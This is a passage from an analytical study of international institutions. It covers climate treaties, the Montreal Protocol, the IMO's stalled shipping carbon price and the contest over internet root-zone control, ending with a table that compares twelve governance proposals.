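A large loss of sovereignty cannot explain that failure, because the proposed specialised agency would have had almost no power over its members. No great power backed the campaign, which never offered the reluctant governments a definite benefit.

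### The IPCC and the Framework Convention

UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization founded the IPCC in 1988. An earlier advisory group had consisted of a few scientists appointed as individuals, and American officials in particular wanted a process that included governments. The panel's members are therefore governments, now 195 of them, and volunteer scientists write its reports. The newer UN scientific panel on AI differs in that its members serve as individuals.

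Governments approve the outline of an IPCC report, and governments and observer organisations nominate its authors. The authors assess published research and do none of their own for the report. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. Government delegates then meet for about a week to approve the "summary for policymakers" line by line, with the authors in the room. Every sentence needs consensus and must be consistent with the full report, which the governments accept without discussing each line.

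Delegates can remove an awkward fact from the summary this way. In 2014 they cut figures showing how emissions had grown in different income groups of countries, because several governments feared how negotiators would use them. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. The authors also lose some freedom over the wording, but governments that may not like it still consent to it, and a government finds it hard to call a sentence biased a month after approving it.

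The Framework Convention on Climate Change followed in 1992. Rich countries agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but the United States had insisted that the target not be binding. The United States then became the first industrialised country to ratify, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, and every other country followed.

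The climate convention's members have never adopted a rule for voting on important decisions. The draft rules included a majority option, but oil exporters and others objected to it at the first conference in 1995, six years after the Hague signatories had asked for decisions without unanimity. The members have worked by consensus ever since.

### Kyoto's penalty

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 came closer to the Hague plan than any other climate treaty. It set binding limits for industrial countries that would together cut their emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level in 2008–2012. Poorer countries had no limits. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound rich countries but not poor ones over the same period. President Clinton signed the protocol in 1998 anyway, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

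The Kyoto Protocol could enter into force only after 55 parties had ratified it, including industrial countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for about 36%, so the others could reach the threshold without it, but only if Russia, with about 17%, ratified. Russia did not do so until late 2004. The rule weighted countries by emissions, much as the 1994 seabed agreement required a minimum number of mining states, but the threshold was low enough for the treaty to take effect without the largest emitter.

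Kyoto's compliance committee had a facilitative branch, which gave advice, and an enforcement branch. The enforcement branch's ten members served as individuals and could decide by a three-quarters vote, provided it included a majority of the members from industrial countries and a majority of those from developing countries. A government could not veto a ruling against itself. If a country exceeded its emissions limit, the branch would deduct 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne of excess, require a plan for catching up, and bar it from selling emission permits.

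Suppose a country could emit 500 million tonnes over the five years but emitted 520 million, and did not buy permits to cover the difference. It would owe the extra 20 million tonnes plus 30%, or 26 million tonnes. If its allowance for the next five years was 480 million tonnes, it would have 454 million left. The extra 30% worked like interest at about 5.4% a year, so that a country would gain nothing by delaying its cuts.

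But the same country would also help negotiate its next allowance. If it negotiated 506 million tonnes instead of 480 million, it would still have 480 million after the penalty. It could also refuse to accept any limit for the next period, as Japan, Russia and New Zealand did, leaving nothing to deduct the penalty from. Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, announced in December 2011 that it was leaving the protocol. The protocol required an amendment before penalties could be legally binding, and its members never passed one.

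The enforcement branch did use its other powers. In 2008 it suspended Greece from emissions trading for several months because the Greek system for measuring emissions did not meet the rules. Greece fixed the system and returned to trading. This was a level 5 decision, but it concerned only how Greece measured emissions, and complying demanded little of the country.

### Paris and the American withdrawals

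Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target. It must report on its progress and, every five years, submit a new target that is supposed to be more ambitious than the last. A country that misses its target faces no penalty. A committee of experts helps countries that fall behind on their procedural duties, and it must do so in a "non-punitive" way.

Negotiators worded the Paris Agreement partly so that the United States could join without the Senate's consent. On the last day, American officials noticed that the final draft said rich countries "shall" set economy-wide targets, where they had expected "should". They insisted on "should" because a legal duty to set targets might have required the Senate's consent. The change allowed President Obama to join on his own authority. The agreement entered into force in under a year, with the United States, China and India among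 its members.

When joining a treaty doesn't require legislative approval, a president can also withdraw unilaterally. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020 and rejoined in early 2021. The United Nations notice *United States of America* (2025) records a second withdrawal, effective 27 January 2026.

President Trump then went further and, on 7 January 2026, ordered the United States to leave 66 bodies, including the IPCC and the Framework Convention (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). For UN bodies, the order defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law allowed, and Just Security observed that this did not quite amount to leaving the treaty. But the government formally withdrew from the convention on 27 February, with effect a year later, according to the notice in the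 United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). The IPCC has no treaty to leave, so the United States only has to stop taking part.

Stiell (2026), in *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy*, replied for the UN climate office that the United States had been instrumental in creating the convention and the Paris Agreement. The United States had also obtained many of the terms it asked for. The convention did not require it to cut emissions by any amount, and the IPCC could not require it to do anything. The order's only stated reason was that membership was against American interests, and its list of bodies also included the International Cotton Advisory Committee. Softer terms could not have kept the United States in, because it had hardly any obligations left to relax.

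### From Vienna to Montreal

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. European governments did much less, and several had large producers to protect.

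Governments were still deadlocked over CFCs when they met in Vienna in March 1985. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to ban CFC sprays, which they had mostly done already. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, which it already had, with plenty of capacity to spare. Each proposal would have put the cost on the other side. The two sides signed a convention that promised research and exchange of information but set no limits on CFCs, and they agreed to keep negotiating.

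Two months later three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. Nobody had predicted a loss of that size, and satellite measurements soon showed that it extended over all of Antarctica. Scientists did not know the cause, and some suspected natural changes in air currents. The decisive evidence that chlorine caused the loss came from aircraft flights in August and September 1987, too late for the negotiators to use.

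American industry changed its position in September 1986, when the main association of companies that made or used CFCs said it would accept international limits. So did DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply. Environmental lawyers had sued to force the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate, so the companies could expect American rules with or without a treaty. They preferred rules that also applied to their European competitors. DuPont could also hope to earn more from substitutes than from CFCs, which were by then cheap and which many firms knew how to make.

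Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required members to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century and to freeze their use of halons, which are chemicals used in fire extinguishers. It could enter into force once eleven countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so it could not start without most of the large users.

### Trade measures, money and majority votes

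The protocol bars members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside it and from importing products that contain them, such as refrigerators, from those countries. A rule like this hardly hurts outsiders when a treaty has only a few members, but once the United States, Europe and Japan all belong, an outsider loses its best markets and its main suppliers. Each new member increased the economic losses from staying out.

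Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, but China and India still refused to join. They used few CFCs in 1987 but expected to sell hundreds of millions of refrigerators, and they objected to paying more for technology when rich countries had damaged the ozone layer. At a meeting in London in 1990, members created the Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. The American government had opposed a separate fund only weeks earlier. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. A committee of seven rich and seven developing countries runs the fund. If it cannot reach consensus, its decisions need a majority in each group.

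The protocol also has the kind of decision-making that the Hague signatories wanted. If members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts for any chemical already on the list, as long as it includes a majority of both the rich and the developing countries. These "adjustments" bind every member, including those that voted against, and need no ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members have always reached consensus on adjustments, so no government has yet been outvoted, but the possibility of a vote probably makes it less useful to hold out.

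| | Who sets a country's limit | Can a majority bind the rest? | After a missed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague authority, 1989 (never created) | The authority | Yes, "on occasion" | "Appropriate measures" |
| Framework Convention, 1992 | Nobody | No | Nothing |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Negotiators, for industrial countries | No | 1.3 tonnes deducted for each tonne of excess |
| Paris, 2015 | The country itself | No | Nothing |
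| Montreal, 1987 | Negotiators, with later adjustments | Yes, for chemicals already listed | Help, then warnings, then loss of trading rights |

The members used adjustments and amendments to turn a 50% cut into an almost complete ban. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that someone was making the banned CFC-11 again, and they traced much of it to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell sharply within about a year. A 2022 UN assessment projected that the ozone layer would recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

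### Why ozone was easier

The Montreal Protocol's expected benefits to the United States exceeded its costs by an unusually wide margin. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion by 2075, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It estimated benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. For Kyoto, the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated an American cost of $325 billion and a benefit of $12 billion. These estimates depend heavily on the value placed on future lives and damage, and Kyoto's supporters saw it as a first step towards larger benefits. But no plausible adjustment for either point would make the two treaties look similar to an American president.

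Substitutes for most uses of ozone-depleting chemicals were not ready when the ozone treaty was signed in 1987, although people often credit its success to their availability. DuPont had scaled back its search for substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, so the prospect of a treaty helped to produce them. It mattered more that a few chemical companies could reasonably expect to develop substitutes and sell them to the same customers. Coal and oil producers had no similar replacement to sell, and some countries depend mainly on fuel exports.

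The small number of producers also made the rules easier to enforce. Officials could count the output of a few dozen factories, and the trade ban worked because the first members controlled most of the market. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, comes from nearly every vehicle, power station and cement works in the world.

The ozone hole's influence is harder to judge. Governments had already agreed in Vienna to negotiate limits before anyone published the discovery of the hole, and the American government based its case on the older theory of gradual global ozone loss. However, the hole made delay look reckless, and newspapers printed the satellite pictures. The hole probably had its largest effect after Montreal. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists confirmed that ozone was thinning over populated areas too. DuPont announced within days that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990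 the protocol's members agreed to phase them out.

Low cost and a willing great power explain why the treaty began. The trade ban and the fund explain why China, India and more than a hundred other countries joined, even though they had less to gain and had not caused the damage. The same combination seems to have worked again in 2022, when the US Senate, which had never accepted Kyoto, approved an amendment to the treaty to cut hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. American manufacturers had the next generation of substitutes ready and wanted access to foreign markets.

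### The vote on a carbon price for shipping

In 2025 the IMO came close to adopting a climate rule for ships with some of the features that had worked for ozone. Its Net-Zero Framework combined a fuel standard with a price on emissions, according to IMO (2025), and was a new chapter in an existing pollution treaty. Ships that missed the standard would have to buy "remedial units", initially priced at $100 or $380 a tonne depending on how far they missed it. The money would go into a fund to help especially developing countries. Ports already inspect foreign ships, and a majority of governments could adopt the rule.

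KAPSARC's *Changing Tides* reports that the IMO approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, with many abstentions. The vote was unusual because IMO members normally decide by consensus. The United States had walked out of the talks a few days earlier and urged others to follow. According to Carbon Brief's *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*, the walkout did not seriously disrupt the meeting because the United States is not one of the biggest players in international shipping.

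The next vote was to be in October and needed a two-thirds majority. In August, four members of the American cabinet called the framework a carbon tax by "an unaccountable UN organization" and said that it would favour China and shut out American liquefied natural gas (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025, *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*). They told other member states that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate". On 10 October, a week before the vote, the State Department threatened any country that voted in favour (Columbia Law School, *State Department Blocks Global Carbon Tax from International Maritime Organization*). It was considering measures including port bans, extra port fees and visa restrictions on ships' crews.

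The members never voted on the framework. Singapore moved to adjourn for a year and Saudi Arabia called for a vote on the motion, according to Offshore Energy (2025). The motion passed by 57 to 49, according to Bureau Veritas, which inspects and certifies ships.

Even if a clear majority at the meeting supported the framework, as Offshore Energy says, that would not have been enough to adopt it. With the same 106 countries voting, adoption would have needed 71 votes, including at least 22 from countries that chose delay. Only 49 countries opposed the delay, so at least 14 of the 63 that had approved the draft in April did not. Some of them may have wanted more time for a compromise, and oil exporters had opposed the framework from the beginning. Still, it is hard to believe that the American threats had no influence on governments whose ships and exports depend on American ports.

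Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, found the framework largely intact in early September after another year of talks, despite pressure from the United States and several oil producers. But by the time the IMO's environment committee met in London on 30 November, some delegations were arguing that the pollution treaty did not allow mandatory payments. The IMO gave up the day it had reserved for the adoption vote (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week*, 2026).

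The meeting ended on 4 December with an outline for a new text. Most members, including the European Union, China and Brazil, still supported the old framework, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The outline replaces the framework's two sets of emission limits with one, which would split in two later, and does not yet set the numbers. It also lets companies invest in cleaner shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. They could earn a return on these investments, so a company might profit from missing its target. Saudi Arabia and Iraq were among the countries behind this option. The United States opposes any mandatory carbon price and has proposed a voluntary reward scheme, as MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports.

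The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the later work on guidelines and verification harder (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He has a point, because governments have to enforce the rule in their own ports and on their own ships. But the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames a handful of countries for the delay. If the IMO's members will vote only when the main opponents agree, majority voting gives them little advantage over consensus.

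Negotiations on the new text resume in the spring of 2027. The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions* gives 15 October 2027 as a possible date for resuming the adjourned session. The rules could then take effect in 2029 at the earliest, with the first year of compliance in 2030. The International Chamber of Shipping, shipowners' main trade body, was disappointed by the delay because its members want one global rule instead of separate regional charges. Pacific island states had asked for a flat levy on all ship emissions and already regarded the 2025 framework as a compromise. Tuvalu's foreign minister, Simon Kofe, has said these states are willing to "bring the fight elsewhere", possibly to the International Court of Justice.

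## Proposals to put the internet under intergovernmental control

The United States had to threaten other governments to delay the shipping rule. It had less need of threats to keep internet names out of United Nations control, because the naming system already worked and an American corporation ran it under agreements with the American government. Governments that wanted a change had to persuade the United States to give up its role, and they failed in 2005 and again in 2012. In 2014 the United States offered to hand over that role, but not to those governments.

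### What the root zone controls

When someone types an address ending in .org, their internet provider's computer has to find the machines that keep the directory for .org. It looks them up in the root zone file, a short database that lists every top-level domain (.org, .com, country domains such as .uk) and the machines that keep its directory. Root servers around the world publish copies of this file. If someone deleted .org from it, people would gradually become unable to reach any .org site by name, though the sites would still be running.

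From 1998, ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, managed this system under agreements with the US Department of Commerce. If the organisation that ran .org wanted to move its directory to new machines, it sent a request to ICANN, whose staff checked it and passed it to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an office of the Department of Commerce. NTIA authorised the change, and Verisign, the company that also runs .com, then edited the file and distributed it to the root server operators.

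NTIA (2014) described its role as procedural, and the agency mostly checked that ICANN had followed the rules. Other governments worried because it could, in theory, refuse a change that a country needed or order the deletion of a country's domain. It is not known to have done either, but a government in a dispute with the United States could rely only on American restraint. The United States also influenced ICANN outside the formal procedure. In August 2005, after thousands of complaints, the Department of Commerce asked ICANN to delay approving .xxx, a domain for pornography, and ICANN postponed the decision.

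In its policy statement of June 1998, the American government had promised to hand over this role to private leadership, and it made no mention of a transfer to other governments.

### Four models and their supporters

The United Nations held a World Summit on the Information Society in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. At Geneva, governments could not agree on who should run the internet, so they asked the Secretary-General to set up a group to study the question. The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) had 40 members from governments, companies and civil society, who served as individuals. According to IP-Watch, the United States stayed out so that it would not have to agree to the final report.

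The group agreed that no single government should have a "pre-eminent role" in running the internet. It could not agree on what should replace the American role, so it offered four models.

| | Who would supervise ICANN | Who would set wider internet policy | Place of companies and civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | A Global Internet Council within the United Nations | The same council | Advisers |
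| Model 2 | No new body, but perhaps a stronger committee of governments inside ICANN | No new authority, though a forum could make recommendations | Equal to governments in the forum |
| Model 3 | An International Internet Council | The same council, where no other organisation was responsible | Advisers |
| Model 4 | A committee appointed by a Global Internet Policy Council | The policy council | Observers on the council, equals in a forum, with companies leading the technical body |

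Model 1 went furthest. Its council would have overseen additions to and deletions from the root zone, set policy on spam, privacy and cybercrime, and arbitrated disputes, which puts it at levels 3 and 5. The group did not specify how the council would vote. But only some governments from each region would have had seats, so the council would have been supranational in that it could have made decisions about countries that had no part in them.

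The WSIS Executive Secretariat's *Compilation of Comments Received on the Report of the Working Group* (2005) records governments' views. The Arab Group chose Model 1 and considered it the minimum. The African Group wanted a new body to take over everything the American government supervised. Turkey asked for three bodies under the United Nations, much like Model 4. Israel chose Model 2, while Canada opposed any new treaty organisation and praised the Americans' light oversight. Japan saw merit in all four models, and South Korea was most concerned about control over its own country's domain. None of these governments singled out Model 3. The United States replied that existing structures had worked well.

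Opinion outside governments leaned towards Model 2, but some critics disliked both sides' positions. The Internet Governance Project, a group of academics, objected to the American government's unilateral role. It also objected to the working group's assumption that only governments should make public policy, because a technical decision about the internet is often also a political one.

### How the Tunis summit ended with a forum

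The European Union had been close to the American position. On 28 September 2005 it proposed a "new cooperation model", which would include international procedures for changing the root zone. The American delegate answered that the United States would keep its historic role in authorising changes, as ITU's *Cracks appear in Fortress Internet* (2005) reports. (The ITU, the International Telecommunication Union, is the UN agency for telecommunications and helped to organise the summit.)

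Accounts differ on how much the EU wanted. What appears to be an American diplomatic cable, published by the New Zealand site Scoop, describes a plan to move much of the internet's management to an intergovernmental body and reports that Iran, Cuba, Brazil, China and Saudi Arabia promptly supported it. In *From Oversight to Enhanced Cooperation*, Hendon, the British official who led the EU's negotiators, remembers a proposal that had already moved well away from government oversight.

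The American Secretary of State, Condoleezza Rice, complained about the proposal in a letter to her British counterpart, Jack Straw. A journalist later described it as the letter that won the battle. Hendon says the letter had no effect on the negotiators and that no minister mentioned it to him. He had some reason to play down American pressure, but the EU's members had disagreed from the beginning, so their position might have softened without the letter.

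Two days before the summit opened in Tunis, the delegates were still deadlocked over the root zone. Hendon decided they needed wording that was not already associated with any country and that each could interpret in its own way. He chose "enhanced cooperation", partly because he did not remember anyone using the term in the recent talks. The Americans and Brazil, which was speaking informally for the other side, both said they could possibly accept his text. The delegates agreed on a revised version late the following evening. Hendon thinks Iran was the last to withdraw its objection.

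The Tunis Agenda, the final document of the World Summit on the Information Society, supported parts of both sides' positions. It recognised that existing arrangements had "worked effectively", and also that all governments should have an "equal role and responsibility" for governing the internet. Enhanced cooperation would help governments carry out that role, but not in day-to-day technical matters. The document also stated that countries should not be involved in decisions about one another's domains. This addressed, in principle, the fear that a country's domain could be deleted, but NTIA continued to authorise every change.

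The only new body was the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting open to governments, companies, engineers and campaigners. Its mandate, reproduced in IP Justice's *The Mandate of the IGF*, begins with discussing public policy and helping other organisations talk to each other. The forum is a level 2 body with no authority over ICANN. Governments that had wanted a UN council accepted it as the start of a process, and the United States could accept it because it left control of the root zone unchanged.

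### India's committee and the Dubai treaty

India tried again in October 2011. In *India's proposal for a United Nations Committee for Internet-Related Policies*, Singh (2011) complained to the General Assembly that governments had done nothing substantial about enhanced cooperation in six years. He proposed a committee of 50 states to develop global internet policies, arbitrate disputes, and "coordinate and oversee" the bodies that ran the internet. Companies, civil society, international organisations and engineers would each have an advisory group. A share of domain registration fees would help fund the committee's research.

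Singh insisted that India did not want governments to control the internet or have the last word. That was hard to reconcile with his proposed committee, which would have had only governments as members and would have overseen the technical bodies. He justified the committee by the need for quick decisions, but it would have met for only two weeks a year. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, an Indian member of parliament, called it "a solution in search of a problem", according to Index on Censorship. The committee was never created.

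The next attempt used an existing treaty, the ITU's International Telecommunication Regulations, which dated from 1988, when most telephone companies were state monopolies. The country where a call began paid the country where it ended. Pepper and Sharp, who worked for the network equipment maker Cisco, explain that these payments had become a subsidy for poorer countries, which received more calls than they made. The internet and cheaper ways of routing calls had reduced this income. Many governments therefore had a financial reason to want new rules, whatever they thought about the root zone.

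Delegates from 151 countries met in Dubai in December 2012 to revise the regulations. Russia, China, Saudi Arabia and several others announced a draft that would have given states the right to manage internet names, numbers and addresses. The United States, Britain and their allies got these provisions removed, and the final treaty did not mention the internet.

The parts that remained in dispute were mild. Countries would "endeavour" to keep networks secure and to limit "unsolicited bulk electronic communications", meaning spam. Another clause excluded content, but Pepper and Sharp feared that governments could still use the spam article to justify filtering email. A separate, non-binding resolution, ITU's *To foster an enabling environment for the greater growth of the Internet* (2012), repeated the sentence about the equal role of all governments and instructed the agency's head to play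 an active part in the internet's development. The United States had accepted the same sentence in Tunis, but the final resolution left out the Tunis paragraph praising the existing arrangements, which several countries had asked to include.

Pepper and Sharp think the dispute over a different sentence did more than any other disagreement to split the conference. Sudan and Cuba, both under American sanctions, wanted the treaty to recognise that states have a right of access to telecommunication services. According to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* (2012), opponents replied that human rights belong to individuals, not states. On the second-to-last night Iran called for a vote, and a majority added the sentence to the preamble. The United States, Britain, Sweden and others then announced that they would not sign.

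Eighty-nine countries signed the treaty, including Russia, China, Brazil and most Arab states. Another 55 did not, including the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia and most of Europe. India also refused, despite its proposal the previous year. The chairman, Mohamed al-Ghanim, asked the 55 "to think again" (Khalil, 2012). The treaty took effect for its members in 2015, but the others kept the 1988 version. Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* (2012) pointed out that the conference had in effect created two sets of rules for the same networks.

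Signing would have restricted the United States very little. It objected mainly to the precedent of a UN agency making internet policy by majority vote, and a softer text could not remove that objection as long as the ITU was writing it.

### Why the existing system was hard to replace

The failure of the atomic talks in the 1940s left atomic energy without international control, whereas ICANN kept working after the internet talks failed. The United States could therefore wait, while its opponents had to agree among themselves on a replacement. Judging by the four models, they were far from agreeing.

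They also had few complaints about how the Americans did the job. In one draft for Tunis, collected by the World Summit on the Information Society, Iran objected to the predominance of one government but kept a line appreciating how that government had handled the task.

A group of governments could have set up its own root zone without American permission. The root server operators had no formal relationship with any authority, and internet providers chose which servers to consult. But with two competing roots, the same address could lead to different sites, and companies in a country that switched would have risked losing customers abroad. Countries had an easier way to get much of what they wanted. China, for example, could censor sites and regulate providers at home while using the same root as everyone else.

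Private ownership strengthened the American position, much as it now gives AI companies a say in who governs their models. A UN council would have needed the cooperation of engineers and firms that mostly preferred ICANN. But the influence of private bodies is hard to separate from that of the American government, because the two were on the same side in 2005 and 2012.

### Snowden and the American offer

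In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, began to reveal how extensively the agency collected internet communications. This surveillance had nothing to do with the root zone, the list of top-level domains, because editing that list does not let anyone read email. But the United States' case for keeping its role in overseeing the root zone had depended on other countries trusting it to be a neutral caretaker.

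Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, denounced the surveillance at the UN General Assembly in September and called for multilateral rules for the internet. In October the heads of ICANN and nine other technical organisations met in Montevideo. They warned that surveillance was damaging public trust and called for faster globalisation of ICANN. This must have worried Washington more than further criticism from Iran would have, because these organisations had been its allies against the United Nations.

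On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to hand its role to the "global multistakeholder community", meaning the companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments that take part in ICANN. It asked ICANN to organise the drafting of a plan, which had to have broad support, strengthen multistakeholder decision-making, keep the naming system secure, satisfy its users and preserve an open internet. NTIA would not accept a government-led or intergovernmental replacement. Both houses of Congress had already passed resolutions supporting the existing approach.

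The announcement did not mention Snowden. NTIA described the handover as the last step of a privatisation planned since 1997, which is partly true. In 2009 the government had already given up its exclusive right to review ICANN's performance. But the original plan aimed to finish by 2000, and in 2005 American delegates had promised to keep the root zone role. Internet Commerce Association's *U.S. Plans to Relinquish IANA Contract in 2015* (2014) described the announcement as adding to a debate that had begun in Montevideo. Snowden's disclosures probably explain the timing better than they explain the decision itself. A government with no such plan would have found it much harder to make that decision within nine months of the disclosures.

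The ITU's head, Hamadoun Touré, welcomed the news. The scholar Milton Mueller was more cautious. CircleID (2014) quotes him as saying that ICANN, like any organisation, wanted autonomy and that others would need to keep it in check.

### The accountability design of the handover

The American contract had been the main outside check on ICANN, because NTIA could give the work to someone else. In March 2012 NTIA had rejected ICANN's renewal bid as inadequate, and it accepted an improved one only in July. Once the contract ended, nobody would have authority over ICANN's board.

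Working groups open to anyone spent two years on a replacement, and ICANN submitted their plan in March 2016. A separate affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers, took over the day-to-day work on the root zone. A committee drawn mainly from the registries that run top-level domains monitors its performance. If the affiliate does badly, a review can recommend moving the work elsewhere. The organisations responsible for internet addresses and technical standards have their own agreements with ICANN and can end them.

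The plan also gave five groups inside ICANN joint powers over its board. They represent the regional address registries, the managers of country domains, the businesses and others concerned with domains like .com, ordinary users, and governments. Together they can reject ICANN's budget, block changes to its bylaws and remove directors. To dismiss the whole board, at least four of the five must agree and no more than one may object. An independent panel can decide whether ICANN has broken its bylaws, and its rulings are binding and enforceable in California courts.

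Governments form one of the five groups that can challenge decisions by ICANN's board, and ordinary users form another. Governments also advise the board through a committee. The board needs a 60% vote to reject the committee's advice, but only if no government formally objected to that advice. Any member of the committee, including the United States, can therefore remove this protection by objecting. Governments also have no say when the other groups challenge a board decision that carried out the committee's advice. These rules make it difficult for governments to take over ICANN from the inside, which was the route that American critics feared most.

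### Congress, the courts and the end of the contract

Nobody in Congress wanted the United Nations to run the root zone, but members disagreed about how to prevent it. Opponents of the handover, led in 2016 by Senator Ted Cruz, argued that China, Russia and Iran would gain influence once the American government left. Supporters thought keeping the contract would help those governments by giving them their best argument for a UN takeover. Courthouse News wrote that supporters wanted to correct the "misperception" that the United States controlled the internet.

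Congress used spending laws to stop NTIA from giving up its role before the end of September 2016. In 2015 the House voted 378 to 25 for a bill that would have let Congress review the plan first, but the Senate never passed it. In September 2016 Cruz failed to get another delay into a temporary budget law. The attorneys general of Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas then sued, as Light Reading's *GOP Fails to Block Transfer of Net-Naming Operation* (2016) reported. They argued, among other things, that the government was giving away public property without Congress's consent. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, had concluded that month that the root zone file was probably not government property.

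The Internet Society's *IANA Amicus Brief* (2016) lists technology trade groups and technical bodies that backed the handover in court. The judge refused to block it on 30 September, the contract expired that night, and the four states dropped their case two weeks later, according to Domain Mondo's *IANA Transition* (2016). The administration could complete the handover by letting the contract expire, so it did not need a treaty or the two-thirds Senate majority that the seabed convention lacked.

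### Whether the handover prevented something worse

The conditions of the American offer fit the idea that a strong state may give up some control to prevent a worse outcome. NTIA ruled out intergovernmental control, the result it feared, before anyone had written a plan, and supporters defended the handover as a way to weaken the case for UN control.

It is less clear that a UN takeover was likely, because the United States had kept the root zone out of the Dubai treaty and its opponents had no practical way to seize the root zone file. The more realistic danger was that the United States would slowly lose allies such as Brazil, whose government hosted a conference in April 2014 that supported shared decision-making by governments, companies and civil society. The United States also gave up little. It lost a procedural step that it had hardly ever used to overrule anyone, and ICANN stayed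 in California under American courts and sanctions law. The case therefore suggests that a strong state may give up a small power to protect an arrangement it likes, but it is weak evidence about whether such a state would give up a power it valued.

The new arrangement faced a hard test in 2022, when Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke the Russian domain .ru after Russia's invasion. ICANN refused, saying that it had no authority to punish a country and no role in deciding who could use the internet. If NTIA had still been authorising changes, Ukraine could have made the same request to the American government, and any answer would have looked like foreign policy.

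### The permanent forum

The Internet Governance Forum began in 2006 with a five-year mandate, which governments renewed in 2010 and 2015. Enhanced cooperation made less progress. The second UN working group on the subject finished in 2018 without agreeing on recommendations, largely because governments still disagreed about whether the term required a new body.

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly reviewed the summit's results after twenty years. Its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) makes the forum permanent, with a secretariat in the UN's economic and social department. It reaffirms that internet governance should involve governments, companies, civil society and engineers, and repeats the commitment to enhanced cooperation without defining it. Governments adopted the document by consensus, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*.

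According to Global Partners Digital (2025), developing countries complained during the talks that decisions affecting them were increasingly made by governments and companies in richer countries. Late in the negotiations, governments discussed giving themselves a separate segment within the forum. The compromise asks the forum to set up a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders". India thought the whole text was not ambitious enough, according to a commentary on CircleID, but nobody asked for a vote. A permanent forum was easy to accept because it still cannot bind anyone. The General Assembly did not settle the forum's long-term funding and invited the Secretary-General to propose a solution.

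## Whether great-power consent or sovereignty cost decided the outcomes

The permanent Internet Governance Forum had both great-power consent and a low sovereignty cost, so it cannot show which mattered more. Most of the twelve proposals have the same problem, but in a few, one factor favored success and the other worked against it.

### The twelve proposals side by side

In the table, consent means the position of the pivotal states once negotiators had settled the text. The crisis column shows only that a shock occurred in the preceding years, even if it had no effect. Years are counted from the formal proposal of the listed version, or the start of talks on it, until the institution began work.

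| Proposal | Level asked | Consent of pivotal states | Crisis beforehand | Verification | Years to a working body | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority | 6 | Soviet Union refused | Hiroshima and the war | Ownership, and searches for secret mines | Never | No agreed text |
| IAEA | 4 | Yes | None | Inspection of declared material | 4 (1953–57) | Working |
| Euratom | 6, mostly on paper | Yes | Suez | Commission inspectors | 3 (1955–58) | Working |
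| Seabed authority, 1982 terms | 6 | United States, Britain and West Germany refused | None | Licences and inspection | Never on these terms | Text agreed, in force only as revised |
| Seabed authority, 1994 terms | 5 | Yes, but the United States never ratified | None | Licences and inspection | 4 (1990–94) | Working, without mining rules |
| IPCC | 1 | Yes | None | Nothing to verify | 1 (1987–88) | Working |
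| Hague authority | 3 to 5 | United States, Soviet Union and China did not sign | Ozone hole | Monitoring, method unspecified | Never | Declaration only |
| Montreal Protocol | 5 | Yes, China and India later | Ozone hole | Reports on output and trade | 4 (1985–89) | Working |
| Kyoto compliance system | 5 | United States refused | None | Expert review of emission records | 9 (1997–2006) | In force, working in part |
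| UN control of internet naming | 3 and 5 | United States refused | None | Root zone file is public | Never | No agreed text |
| 2012 telecommunication treaty | 3 | United States, Japan and most of Europe refused | None | None | 3 (2012–15), no new body | In force |
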